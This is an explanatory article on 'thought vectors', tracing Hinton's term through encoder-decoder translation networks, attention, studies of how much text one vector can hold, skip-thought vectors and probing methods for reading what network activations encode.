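# Thought vectors: reading a neural network's activations as what it has computed

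## What a thought vector is

A thought vector is a list of numbers output by a neural network, or by one of its components, that researchers treat as representing what that network or component has computed. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google and the University of Toronto, popularised the term in the mid-2010s, when he used it for a list of numbers inside a new kind of machine-translation system.

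A system of this kind has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads an English sentence one word at a time, revising a list of some thousands of numbers at every word. When the sentence ends, the encoder passes only the final list to the decoder. The decoder uses that list to produce a French sentence one word at a time, ending with a full stop. If the French is a good translation, the numbers must have carried the meaning of the English, or at least as much of it as the translation needed.

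### Neurons, layers and vectors

A neural network consists of artificial neurons, small units of arithmetic with a loose likeness to brain cells. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function f to the sum:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and the result is the neuron's activation for those inputs. In a common type, the rectified linear neuron, f turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Other types can have negative activations.

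Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) describes a network that sorts pictures into hot dogs and everything else. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels sets the activations of 10,000 neurons in the input layer, one for each pixel. The next few layers have a few thousand neurons each, and the output layer has two, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". Engineers call the layers between the input and output layers hidden layers, and their activations hidden states.

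A layer's activations, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. A vector of three numbers marks a point in ordinary space, and a vector of three thousand marks a point in a space of three thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but distance and angle are still defined in it, so two vectors can be near each other or far apart, and they can point the same way or at right angles.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Suppose the first training picture shows a piano, but the "hot dog" neuron comes out high. The standard procedure, backpropagation, works down through the layers from that error, calculating how much each weight contributed to it. Each weight is then shifted slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of pictures, the network sorts well.

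A translation network learns in the same way from pairs of sentences, one English and one French. Training measures the error in the decoder's French words and propagates it back through the decoder into the encoder, so the encoder's weights change only in ways that help the decoder. Because no engineer decides what any number in the vector between them should represent, finding out what the vector holds takes experiments.

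An encoder is any component of a network that turns an input, which need not be a sentence, into a vector. A decoder is a component that turns that vector into an output.

A neural network works on numbers, so software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the network's weights. In a 2008 email, Hinton described a network that gave each word a vector of 100 numbers, such that the vectors of the preceding words were good at predicting the vector of the next. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. MIT Technology Review gives "insane" and "unhinged" as an example, and reports that subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives a result close to the vector for "Rome".

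The transformer, the design behind today's language models, handles its vectors differently from the translation encoder. It keeps one running vector for each token of the text, known as the residual stream. The stream begins as the token's embedding. Each layer then computes a further vector of the same length and adds it on:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + the layer's contribution

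A layer can also use the streams of earlier tokens when computing its contribution, so the vector for "bank" comes to differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the latest token into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It then turns the logits into probabilities.

A transformer therefore never has to pass a whole sentence through one vector. The closest equivalent is the stream at the latest token, because the scores for the next token come from it alone. But when the model processes the next token, its layers can still read all the earlier streams, whereas the translation decoder could not read the encoder's earlier states.

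### Where the term comes from

The idea predates the term "thought vector". In a 2024 interview with the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled arguing since the early 1980s that networks should represent a word as a vector of neural activities, spread over many units that each detect some feature. Philosophers of mind had meanwhile taken up the larger claim about thoughts. Harnad (2001), in *Thoughts as Activation Vectors in Recurrent Nets, or Concentric Epicenters, or...*, replied to Paul Churchland, a philosopher who favoured the neural-network picture of the mind. Harnad argued that Churchland had underrated the Turing Test, which requires a model of the mind to match the whole of human behaviour.

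Hinton himself called the translation vector a "thought" in the slides for a January 2015 lecture, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*. He described the system that Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le had built the year before as "a radically new way to do machine translation", and wrote that the encoder's "final hidden state represents the thought that the sentence expresses". His diagram of the decoder starts with a box labeled "thought". A later slide applies the scheme to pictures, using an image-recognition network as the encoder, and Hinton calls its vector a "percept".

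The full phrase reached readers of technology news on 22 May 2015, when Android Authority's *Google is on the brink of AI capable of natural conversation* (2015) reported on an interview Hinton had given to the Guardian. According to the article, Google was working to encode thoughts as sequences of numbers, and these "thought vectors" might give machines something like common sense within a decade. The encoders took in sentences, and it was an open question whether the resulting vectors should be called thoughts, but the article's wording could suggest that Google already had access to thoughts and was looking for a way to encode them.

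Hinton also spoke about thought vectors at the Royal Society in London that year. Datanami's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019) quotes two uses he proposed in the talk. A search engine with a vector for each sentence could search by what a document means instead of by its words. A network could also learn to model "natural reasoning" from documents represented as sequences of sentence vectors. Hinton thought human-level understanding would probably need networks with trillions of connections; the largest at the time had billions.

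Machines that converse did arrive within the decade, but they work somewhat differently. Language models predict one token at a time and keep a vector for every token. They generally do not compress each sentence into a vector and then reason over the sequence of sentence vectors.

The clearest definition comes from a later set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute* (around 2017), in which Hinton describes "an utterly crazy neural network approach" to translation. One part of the network learns to turn a sentence into a thought vector, a large set of activations that belongs to no particular language, and another part learns to write the translation from that vector.

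"Language independent" was more an aim than a finding. According to the January 2015 slides, the system had so far learned only one pair of languages, and training on one pair doesn't push the encoder to drop features peculiar to English or French. Hinton proposed training encoders and decoders for many languages together. The European Parliament's proceedings would supply the same thought in 25 languages, and training would backpropagate the errors from all 25 decoders to one vector. Because that vector would have to work for every decoder, it would have much less room for features peculiar to any one language.

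The term has since spread beyond translation, and any component's output can be called a thought vector if someone reads it as the record of what the component worked out. Several other names are also in use. Datanami's main source, Hadayat Seddiqi of the legal-technology company InCloudCounsel, prefers "sentence vectors". Datanami itself describes thought vectors as "larger arrays of word vectors", which does not fit the translation encoder, whose list is the same length for a five-word sentence as for a thirty-word one. "Embedding" is now the usual word when the vector is used for comparison or as input to another component. People who build image generators often say "latent vector", and "representation" covers all of these. In *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022), a podcast from Google's venture-capital arm, GV, a host speaks of using "embeddings as representations"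 and means the same set of numbers by both words.

### Which output layer?

"The output layer" can mean the last layer of a whole network or the last layer of one of its components, and the difference affects what a vector can hold. The output layer of a whole network gives its answer. In the hot-dog network, that answer is two numbers, which have room for little else. The output layer of a component gives what the component passes to the rest of the network, so it counts as a hidden layer of the whole network. The Royal Society's *Machine learning conference report*, on the May 2015 meeting at which Hinton described these systems, presents hidden layers in the usual way, as layers between the input and the output that each detect combinations of active neurons in the layer below.

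In Hinton's image example, a hidden layer becomes an output layer. Engineers first train a network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, so its output layer has 1,000 neurons. They then discard that layer, and the last hidden layer becomes the output layer of an image encoder. A second network learns to write captions from this layer's activations. The image network receives no further training, so its activations for a given photograph don't change, and the second network can use only the information they already contain from the sorting task.

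We can look in the same two places in a language model. One is the output layer, which gives the logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. The other is the residual stream just before the output layer, which is the output of all the earlier layers. The logits are a fixed function of that stream, so they cannot contain any information about the text that the stream lacks.

### What a single number means

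A small example shows how one component reads another's vector. Suppose an encoder ends in three activations, (0.9, 0.1, −0.4), and a neuron in the next component has the weights (2, 0, −1). Leave aside the function f. The neuron computes

2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 1.8 + 0 + 0.4 = 2.2

The first number, 0.9, need not stand for anything by itself. If we rotate the vector by 45 degrees in the plane of its first two numbers, it becomes about (0.57, 0.71, −0.4). If we rotate the weights by the same angle, they become about (1.41, 1.41, −1). The neuron now computes 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.4, which is still 2.2, but the total is divided differently among the terms.

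The same holds for any rotation R and vectors of any length, because a rotation preserves the product of two vectors:

(Rw) · (Rv) = w · v

An engineer could do this to a real network. If the encoder's last step is a plain weighted sum, the engineer can build the rotation into its weights and adjust the next component's weights to undo it. The altered network would give the same answer to every input, though nearly every number in the vector between the two components would be different. The network's behaviour therefore did not depend on 0.9 being the first number in the vector, whatever 0.9 stood for.

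This freedom is limited if each neuron in the layer applies its own function f, as rectified linear neurons do. The axes are then no longer interchangeable, because setting negative numbers to zero before a rotation gives a different result from doing it afterwards. Single neurons in such a layer may well have a stable meaning, but a reader of the vector cannot assume that they do.

Hinton says in the GV interview that telling another person "neuron 52 is active" is useless, because no two brains match in fine detail. Similarly, if two networks start training from different random weights, neuron 52 in one has no reason to correspond to neuron 52 in the other.

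Rotating all the vectors together preserves their lengths, the distances and angles between them, and the step from "France" to "Paris". Much research on these vectors therefore deals with directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in a vector. Researchers can add, remove or measure it, and it may correspond to one meaning. In the example, (2, 0, −1) is a direction, and 2.2 measures how strongly the vector contains it.

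### Recovery, structure and use

A claim that a vector holds some piece of information can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

Recovery is the question of whether anyone can get the information out of the vector. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the vector alone, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A more ambitious attempt would reconstruct the sentence word for word. The probe's accuracy needs to be compared with that of always guessing the more common tense, which will also be right much of the time. A powerful probe may also compute the tense itself from traces of the individual words, in which case the encoder kept the words but computed nothing about tense.

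The question of structure is whether the vector splits into meaningful parts. A vector such as (0.9, 0.1, −0.4) can be written as the sum of two others in infinitely many ways, all equally valid as arithmetic. A split starts to be meaningful when the same directions recur across many inputs and each has the same meaning every time, as the step from country to capital does for France and Italy.

Information is used if it affects what the network does. Researchers test this by intervention, changing the vector while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The three-number example shows that information can be recoverable but unused. Suppose the second number, 0.1, records whether the sentence is a question. A probe could recover that fact perfectly, but the next neuron gives the second number a weight of zero, so raising it from 0.1 to 50 would leave the result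 at 2.2.

Changing a number that has a weight of zero doesn't affect the neuron's result, but changes to numbers with nonzero weights can also cancel out. Adding (1, 0, 2) to the vector changes two such numbers, and the result is still 2 × 1.9 − 1.6 = 2.2. A researcher therefore has to test directions as well as single numbers to find out what a component uses. How much of the vector is changed also matters. Replacing the whole vector with one from another sentence should make a translation decoder produce that sentence's translation. This would show that the decoder depends on the vector, but not which part of the vector carries the tense.

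## A whole sentence in one vector: translation networks of 2014

The "thought" in Hinton's lecture slides came from a network that his Google colleagues Sutskever, Vinyals and Le built for *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). They trained it to translate English into French, with a vector of 8,000 numbers as the only link between its two halves. A group at the Université de Montréal was working on nearly the same design with a smaller vector, and its network had much more trouble with long sentences. Translation systems have since moved away from the single vector. The vector's size doesn't explain most of its failures, although researchers first thought it was too small to hold a long sentence.

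### From words to a vector and back

The encoder is a recurrent network, which means that it applies the same weights at every word. Its hidden state after each word depends on its state after the previous word and on the new word's embedding:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

For "the cat sleeps", the encoder combines its starting state with the embedding of "the" to get h₁, combines h₁ with the embedding of "cat" to get h₂, and continues until it reaches the end-of-sentence mark. Its final state, v, is the thought vector.

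If f simply overwrote the state at each step, little of the first word would survive to the end. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe the Montréal group's remedy, a gate for each number in the state:

new value = z × old value + (1 − z) × candidate value

The network computes z, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current word and the previous state. After ten more words, about 60 percent of the old value survives if z stays at 0.95, but only a tenth of a percent if it stays at 0.5. A second gate lets the network ignore the old state when it computes the candidate. Without gates, the group got no meaningful results. The Google network used an older gated design, long short-term memory (LSTM), in which each cell keeps two numbers, a memory and an output. It had four layers of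 1,000 cells, which accounts for the 8,000 numbers.

The decoder is a second recurrent network. In Google's version, v is the decoder's starting state; in Montréal's, the decoder also receives the vector again at every step. At each step, the decoder gives a probability to every word in its French vocabulary, and the probability of a whole translation is the product:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₘ) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

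Suppose the decoder gives "le" a probability of 0.5, then "chat" 0.8, "dort" 0.5 and the end mark 0.9. The probability of the translation "le chat dort" is the product of these four numbers, 0.18. Training adjusts the weights of both networks together to raise the logarithm of this product for the human translation, averaged over 12 million sentence pairs. To translate a new sentence, a search program keeps a few of the most probable partial translations and extends each of them one word at a time.

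The English words x₁, …, xₘ appear on the left of the equation but not on the right, because they can affect the French only through v. So wherever the translation depends on the English sentence, the decoder must be using information from v. But the decoder has also learned French and can finish a common phrase with little information from v, so a fluent translation may depend less on the vector than it seems to.

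### What the networks achieved

The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100. It counts the runs of up to four words that a translation shares with a human one, and penalises translations that are too short. Good translators often choose different words, so even a good translation scores far below 100.

Sutskever and colleagues scored 34.81 on a standard test of English-to-French news translation. The baseline, a conventional system that pieces translations together from a large table of phrase pairs, scored 33.30. This was the first time a purely neural system had beaten such a baseline on a large test, although the best conventional system scored 37.0. The 34.81 came from five networks working together, while one network alone scored 30.59. Each of the five had started from different random weights, so each had its own vector for every sentence.

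Much of that score depended on having the encoder read the English sentence backwards, which raised a single network's BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6. Take a three-word sentence a, b, c, with the translation α, β, γ. In the normal order, each word is three steps away from its translation. In the order c, b, a, α, β, γ, the distances are one, three and five steps. The average is still three, but a is now next to α, and Sutskever and colleagues think this makes it easier for backpropagation to establish the first connections between the two languages. The vector had 8,000 numbers in either case, so its size doesn't explain the gain.

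To compare the vectors, they fed the encoder a few phrases and plotted the results in two dimensions. Phrases clustered by meaning, even when their meanings differed mainly because of word order. A method that only counts words would give "John admires Mary" and "Mary admires John" the same vector. Switching a sentence from active to passive moved its vector relatively little. This is some evidence of structure, but it comes from a few chosen phrases and a two-dimensional plot of 8,000-dimensional vectors.

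Cho and colleagues made similar maps for 5,000 randomly chosen phrases, using a network that was trained on pairs of English and French phrases and encoded each phrase as a vector of 1,000 numbers. One region of the map held mostly phrases about lengths of time, another held countries and regions, and a third held phrases with similar grammar. The third region fits poorly with the idea that the vector records only a thought, since the vector evidently reflects wording too. When the researchers added the network's scores for phrase pairs to the conventional system, BLEU rose from 33.30 to 33.87, and adding a separate neural model of French raised it to 34.64.

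### Trouble with long sentences

The Montréal group then had its network translate whole sentences by itself. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) reports a BLEU score of 13.92 on all sentences and 20.99 on those of 10 to 20 words. The conventional system scored slightly higher on all sentences than on the short ones.

Their examples show how the network failed. One English sentence is about the difficulty of balancing access to licensed marijuana against a ban on cannabis businesses near schools and playgrounds. The French translation is grammatical, but it is about balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection company. The translation kept the ideas of children and businesses in some form, and the decoder built a plausible sentence around them.

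According to Cho and colleagues, "the most obvious explanatory hypothesis" was that a fixed-length vector lacked the capacity for a long and complicated sentence. In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014), from the same group, cut long sentences into clauses that the network could translate with confidence, and found that the translations improved. They also suggested another possible cause, since the network did particularly badly on sentences longer than any in its training data.

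A more lasting solution was to keep one vector for every English word instead of one for the whole sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2015) built such a network in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjecturing that the fixed-length vector was a bottleneck. Two recurrent networks process the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and the vector for each word joins their states at that word. Each vector therefore carries information about the whole sentence, but mostly about the words nearby.

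Before producing each French word, the decoder compares its own state with every one of these vectors and computes a score for each. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the vectors into one:

weight of word j = exp(score of word j) / sum of exp(score) over all the words

context vector = sum over all the words of (weight × vector)

This method is called attention. Suppose the decoder is about to translate "European Economic Area" and the three words have scores of 0, 1 and 3. Their weights are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the context vector consists mostly of the vector for "Area", and the decoder can begin with "zone". It then computes new weights for the next word, "économique". Mixing the vectors also helps with articles. In translating "the man" as "l'homme", the choice between "le", "la" and "l'" depends on the noun that follows, and when the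 network produced "l'", its weights covered both "the" and "man".

Bahdanau and colleagues trained each design twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50.

| Longest training sentence | BLEU with one vector | BLEU with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The single-vector networks got much worse as sentences grew longer. The attention network trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline, even on sentences of 50 words or more.

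These results fit the bottleneck conjecture, but they don't establish that the vector was too small. Training on longer sentences raised the single-vector score by almost four points without enlarging the vector. Besides adding storage, attention also gave the error at each French word a short path back to the English words that word came from. Without attention, the error had to travel back through the rest of the sentence.

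The Google network is even harder to reconcile with the conjecture. It passed each whole sentence through one vector, yet its scores didn't fall on sentences of up to 35 words, and fell only slightly on the longest. Sutskever and colleagues had expected it to fail on long sentences because of its limited memory. They suspected that reading sentences backwards would have improved the Montréal networks in much the same way.

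Two years later, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation*, narrowed the gap further. They trained much deeper networks by adding direct connections between layers, which let errors reach the lower layers more easily during training. A single network scored 37.7 on the same test with attention and 36.3 without it, so attention now added 1.4 points instead of the nine in Bahdanau's comparison. However, their fixed vector included both the final state and the highest value that each number had reached at any point in the sentence, so some information about early words didn't have to last until the end.

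### How much one vector can hold

By a rough calculation, these vectors have far more room than a sentence needs. Picking one word from Google's English vocabulary of 160,000 takes log₂ 160,000, or about 17.3 bits, so thirty words take about 520 bits. A vector of 8,000 numbers, at the usual 32 bits each, has 256,000 bits, nearly 500 times as many. Even the Montréal vector, with 1,000 numbers, has 32,000 bits, while 50 words from its vocabulary of 30,000 need about 740.

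A network can't use every digit, so the real capacity is smaller. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) trained recurrent networks to reproduce a list of 64 random numbers some steps after receiving it. Networks with at least 64 units per layer did so almost perfectly, and smaller ones could not. The capacity was therefore about one number per unit for every type of recurrent network they tested.

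By that measure, the Google encoder could not have stored its input unchanged. Each English word was an embedding of 1,000 numbers, so a 30-word sentence contained 30,000, far more than the state could hold. The encoder had to learn a shorter code and the decoder had to learn to read it, both trained only on errors in the French words. Learning the code was probably harder than storing it. Collins and colleagues likewise concluded that memory for inputs was not a practical limit on recurrent networks. In their experiments, gated networks had slightly lower capacity than plain ones but were far easier to train.

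Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a language model can reproduce from one vector without training an encoder. They froze a trained model's weights and placed one extra input vector, initially random, in front of a text. They then adjusted only that vector, for up to 5,000 steps, until the model predicted the text correctly. Each text needed its own optimisation, which took 10 to 20 minutes for the larger models and longer texts.

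Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, could reproduce 1,568 tokens, several pages of a book, from a single vector of 4,096 numbers. It did equally well on fan fiction published after its training, so it was not relying on memorized text. For random strings of words, the limit was 792 tokens.

The difference between 1,568 and 792 arises because the model can already guess much of an ordinary text. To allow for this, Kuratov and colleagues measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed:

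information gain = bits needed without the vector − bits needed with it

The gain was about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, so the limit is roughly a fixed amount of information, which predictable text uses up more slowly. At 16 bits per number, the vector has 65,536 bits, and the model could use only about 7 percent of them. Even so, 4,900 bits is more than nine times what our 30-word sentence needs.

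To count a success, they required the model to predict 99 percent of the tokens correctly, but they gave it the correct preceding text for each prediction. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that the remaining errors cluster at the first two tokens. When the model has to continue from its own output, one wrong token at the start leads to errors in the text that follows. When they repeated the experiment with 1,568 tokens, accuracy fell from 99.96 percent with the correct text supplied to an average of about 40 percent without it.

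They then used a stricter method, adding one token at a time and moving on only when the model reproduced the whole text so far without a mistake. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, so most of the original result stands. They also cut the model down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. With four layers it could recover 400 tokens, and with one layer only 97. The vector was as long as before, so how much text it can hold depends on the model that reads it.

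An optimisation program found these vectors by searching for inputs that would make the model output a given text, whereas a component of the network produces a thought vector. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for the same text from different random starts, they got vectors that were hardly more alike than those for different texts. A point halfway between two working vectors generally did not work.

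The vectors also made the model worse at using the text. Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions that asked for the most sensible continuation of a passage. The model got 62 percent right from the passage alone, but only 41 percent when they put the passage's optimised vector in front of it. Guessing would have given 25 percent. When they blocked the vector's influence in the first several layers, the model's accuracy recovered, but it could no longer reproduce the passage. They conclude that the vector steers the model towards a particular string of tokens without giving it a summary it can use.

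Trained components have so far stored less text in a vector than this kind of search can. *GradMem* (2026) describes a model that learns to write a text into a vector in one or two optimisation steps. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, one vector held up to 32 tokens at 95 percent accuracy, whereas Kuratov and colleagues had reached 512 with the same model. An encoder that needs no search can do better than GradMem if its training rewards complete storage. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained encoders and decoders together to reproduce 256-token passages from one vector, and they got 95 to 99.6 percent of the tokens right.

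### Where a modern model keeps a sentence

Ordinary language models receive no such training. Badger also froze models trained only to predict the next token, then trained a decoder to rebuild the text from the vector at the last token. The decoder recovered about 5 percent of the tokens in a 512-token passage, hardly more than it got from a network with random weights. With a Llama model of about a billion parameters, it recovered 35 percent of a 16-token passage. A better decoder might recover more, but the gap between these models and the purpose-trained encoders is very large.

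We should expect this difference from the training. Predicting the next token usually requires only a small part of the preceding text, and because a transformer can read the streams at earlier tokens, nothing pushes it to gather the whole text into the latest one. Information about the cat can stay in the stream at "cat" until a layer working on a later token uses it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 30-token sentence produces 960 vectors, one for each token after each layer, and the design doesn't require any one of them to hold the whole sentence.

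## Skip-thought vectors and what probes find in them

Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, trained a sentence encoder using only novels, whereas a translation encoder needs millions of sentence pairs in two languages. They trained it to turn each sentence into a vector that could be used to predict the sentences before and after it, then tested the vectors on tasks the encoder had not been trained on. Hinton suggested the name "skip-thought vectors".

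### Predicting the neighbouring sentences

The design extends a method for learning word embeddings, in which each word has to predict the words around it. One example in the paper is a passage of three sentences, in which a narrator gets home, sees the cat on the steps and finds this strange. A recurrent encoder, much like the Montréal group's, turns the middle sentence into a vector h. One decoder then has to produce the sentence after it from h, and another the sentence before it. Training raises this sum:

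Σₜ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, h) + Σₜ log p(bₜ | b₁, …, bₜ₋₁, h)

The a's are the words of the next sentence, and the b's are the words of the previous sentence. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that a decoder gives to the correct word, based on h and the earlier words in its sentence. The decoders' only information about the middle sentence is h, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps predict the neighbouring sentences. For the sentence about the cat, that might include the first-person narrator and the past tense, while the exact wording matters less.

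Kiros and colleagues trained their encoders on 11,038 books by unpublished authors, containing 74 million sentences and nearly a billion words. One encoder produced a vector of 2,400 numbers. Two others produced 1,200 numbers each, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards. Joining all three outputs gave a vector of 4,800 numbers. The researchers then froze the encoders and trained only linear models on the vectors.

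One task was to judge how closely two sentences are related, on a scale from 1 to 5. Predictions from the 4,800-number vectors had a correlation of 0.858 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best entry in a 2014 competition on the same data had reached 0.841, and the best network trained specifically for the task reached 0.868.

The vectors did less well on other tasks. The linear model correctly judged whether two sentences were paraphrases 73.0 percent of the time, while always answering "yes" would have scored 66.5 percent and the best published system scored 77.4 percent. The vectors scored 76.5 percent at sorting film reviews into positive and negative, compared with 79.4 percent for a well-tuned classifier based on word counts.

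Some of the mistakes suggest that the predictions depended heavily on which words a sentence contained. People rated the relatedness of "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle" at 2.6, while the model predicted 4.4.

### An average of word vectors

Two years later, Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, got better results without training a sentence encoder at all. They took ready-made word embeddings of 300 numbers each and averaged them over the sentence, giving each word w a weight that depends on its frequency p(w) in ordinary text:

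weight of w = a / (a + p(w))

They set a = 0.001, which gives a word that makes up 5 percent of all text a weight of about 0.02 and a word that occurs once in 100,000 words a weight of 0.99. The rarer words therefore contribute most to the average. Finally, they found the direction that the sentence vectors had most in common and removed it from each one.

They compared sentences by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On the relatedness task, the cosines correlated with human ratings at 0.72 for the weighted averages, 0.66 for a plain average, and 0.50 for skip-thought vectors.

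The gap almost disappeared when a trained model replaced the cosine for both methods. The weighted average scored 0.860 and an improved version of skip-thought scored 0.858. The skip-thought vectors evidently contained the information. A cosine weights every direction equally, but a trained model can give more weight to the directions that matter for the task.

An average of word vectors is the same for any word order, so it cannot distinguish "a performer tricks a person" from "a person tricks a performer". If the average matches a trained sentence encoder on relatedness, a high score on that task is poor evidence that the encoder's vector represents who did what to whom. Most of the score seems to come from which words are present.

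Word order made some difference. When Arora and colleagues shuffled the words in every sentence and retrained an LSTM on the relatedness task, its correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.77. On a sentiment task, their average scored 82.2 percent and the best LSTM scored 89.2. They suspected that the average did worse because it gave little weight to common words such as "not".

### How a probe works

A score on a task like relatedness reflects many kinds of information at once. Researchers tried to test for one kind at a time with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the vectors. To test for the tense of the main verb, a researcher freezes the encoder so that its vectors can't adapt to the test, trains the probe on the vectors of sentences labelled "past" or "present", and measures its accuracy on new sentences.

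Suppose an encoder produces vectors of only two numbers, and we have four training sentences.

| Sentence | Tense | Vector | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat slept | past | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| She walked home | past | (0.1, −0.6) | 0.7 |
| The cat sleeps | present | (0.2, 0.7) | −0.5 |
| She walks home | present | (−0.4, −0.3) | −0.1 |

Neither number separates the tenses by itself, but a linear probe can learn the weights (1, −1), which give both past sentences a positive score and both present ones a negative score. These weights define a direction that goes with tense in these vectors. If the new sentence "They opened the door" has the vector (0.6, 0.2), it scores 0.4, and the probe correctly classifies it as past.

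### Ten properties and an untrained encoder

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used this method in *What you can cram into a single vector* to test for ten properties, with 100,000 training sentences for each. They took care to block shortcuts. In the tense task, for instance, no main-verb form appeared in both the training and test sentences, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing that "slept" is past.

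They compared three encoder designs, each trained in seven ways, including translation, reproducing the input, and a version of skip-thought that predicted only the next sentence. They also tested each design with untrained random weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their best recurrent design, which processes the sentence in both directions and keeps the highest value each number reaches across the sentence.

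| Property | Most common answer | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Skip-thought | English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 35.7 | 58.3 |
| Depth of its grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 44.6 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of its main parts | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 81.9 |
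| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 80.6 | 89.1 |
| Whether one word has been replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 71.0 | 75.4 |

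A probe for tense reached 90.3 percent accuracy on skip-thought vectors and 89.2 percent on those of an untrained encoder, a difference of only 1.1 points. On all nine properties other than the test for particular words, the two encoders scored within about 7 points of each other, and the untrained one was ahead on four. Training on translation helped more, particularly with whether the object was singular or plural and with the sentence's main parts.

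The untrained encoder still received useful information, because its inputs were trained word embeddings, which already reflect tense and number. Its random weights mixed these embeddings in a way that depended on their order. English sentences are also redundant. In 95 percent of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so even an average of word vectors gave a good indication of the main verb's tense.

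A low score is also hard to interpret, because one probe's failure to recover information doesn't show that the vector lacks it. When the same design was trained to reproduce its input, storing the words would have helped, but the probe identified the right word only 17.5 percent of the time. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the encoder stored the words in a form too complicated for their probe, which was itself a small neural network.

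### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe has weights of its own, and with enough of them it can fit almost anything. There are 16 ways to label the four sentences in our example "past" or "present", and a straight line can produce 14 of them, whatever the sentences are about. Testing on new sentences can show that a probe has memorized its training examples, but not that it has learned a rule of its own, such as a list of words and their usual parts of speech.

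To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be a preposition and "ran" always a number. Nothing in the English language corresponds to these labels, so the encoder can't have computed them. A probe can get them right on new sentences only by identifying the word from its vector and remembering the label. They call this a control task, and define

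selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied it to ELMo, a recurrent language model that gives each word a vector influenced by the rest of the sentence. A linear probe for parts of speech was 97.2 percent accurate on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, scoring 92.8 percent and 97.3 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by only a tenth of a point.

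The control task also helps to explain the high scores of untrained encoders. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6 percent accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent from a network with random weights. On the random labels, it scored about 65 percent with ELMo's vectors and 76 percent with the untrained network's. Individual words were harder to identify from ELMo's vectors, so the probe must have relied more on something else in them, presumably a representation of grammar.

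Conneau's results may have a similar explanation. Skip-thought training lowered the probe score for identifying words from 88.8 to 35.7 percent, while the score for tense stayed at about 90. The trained encoder may therefore represent tense more directly than the untrained one.

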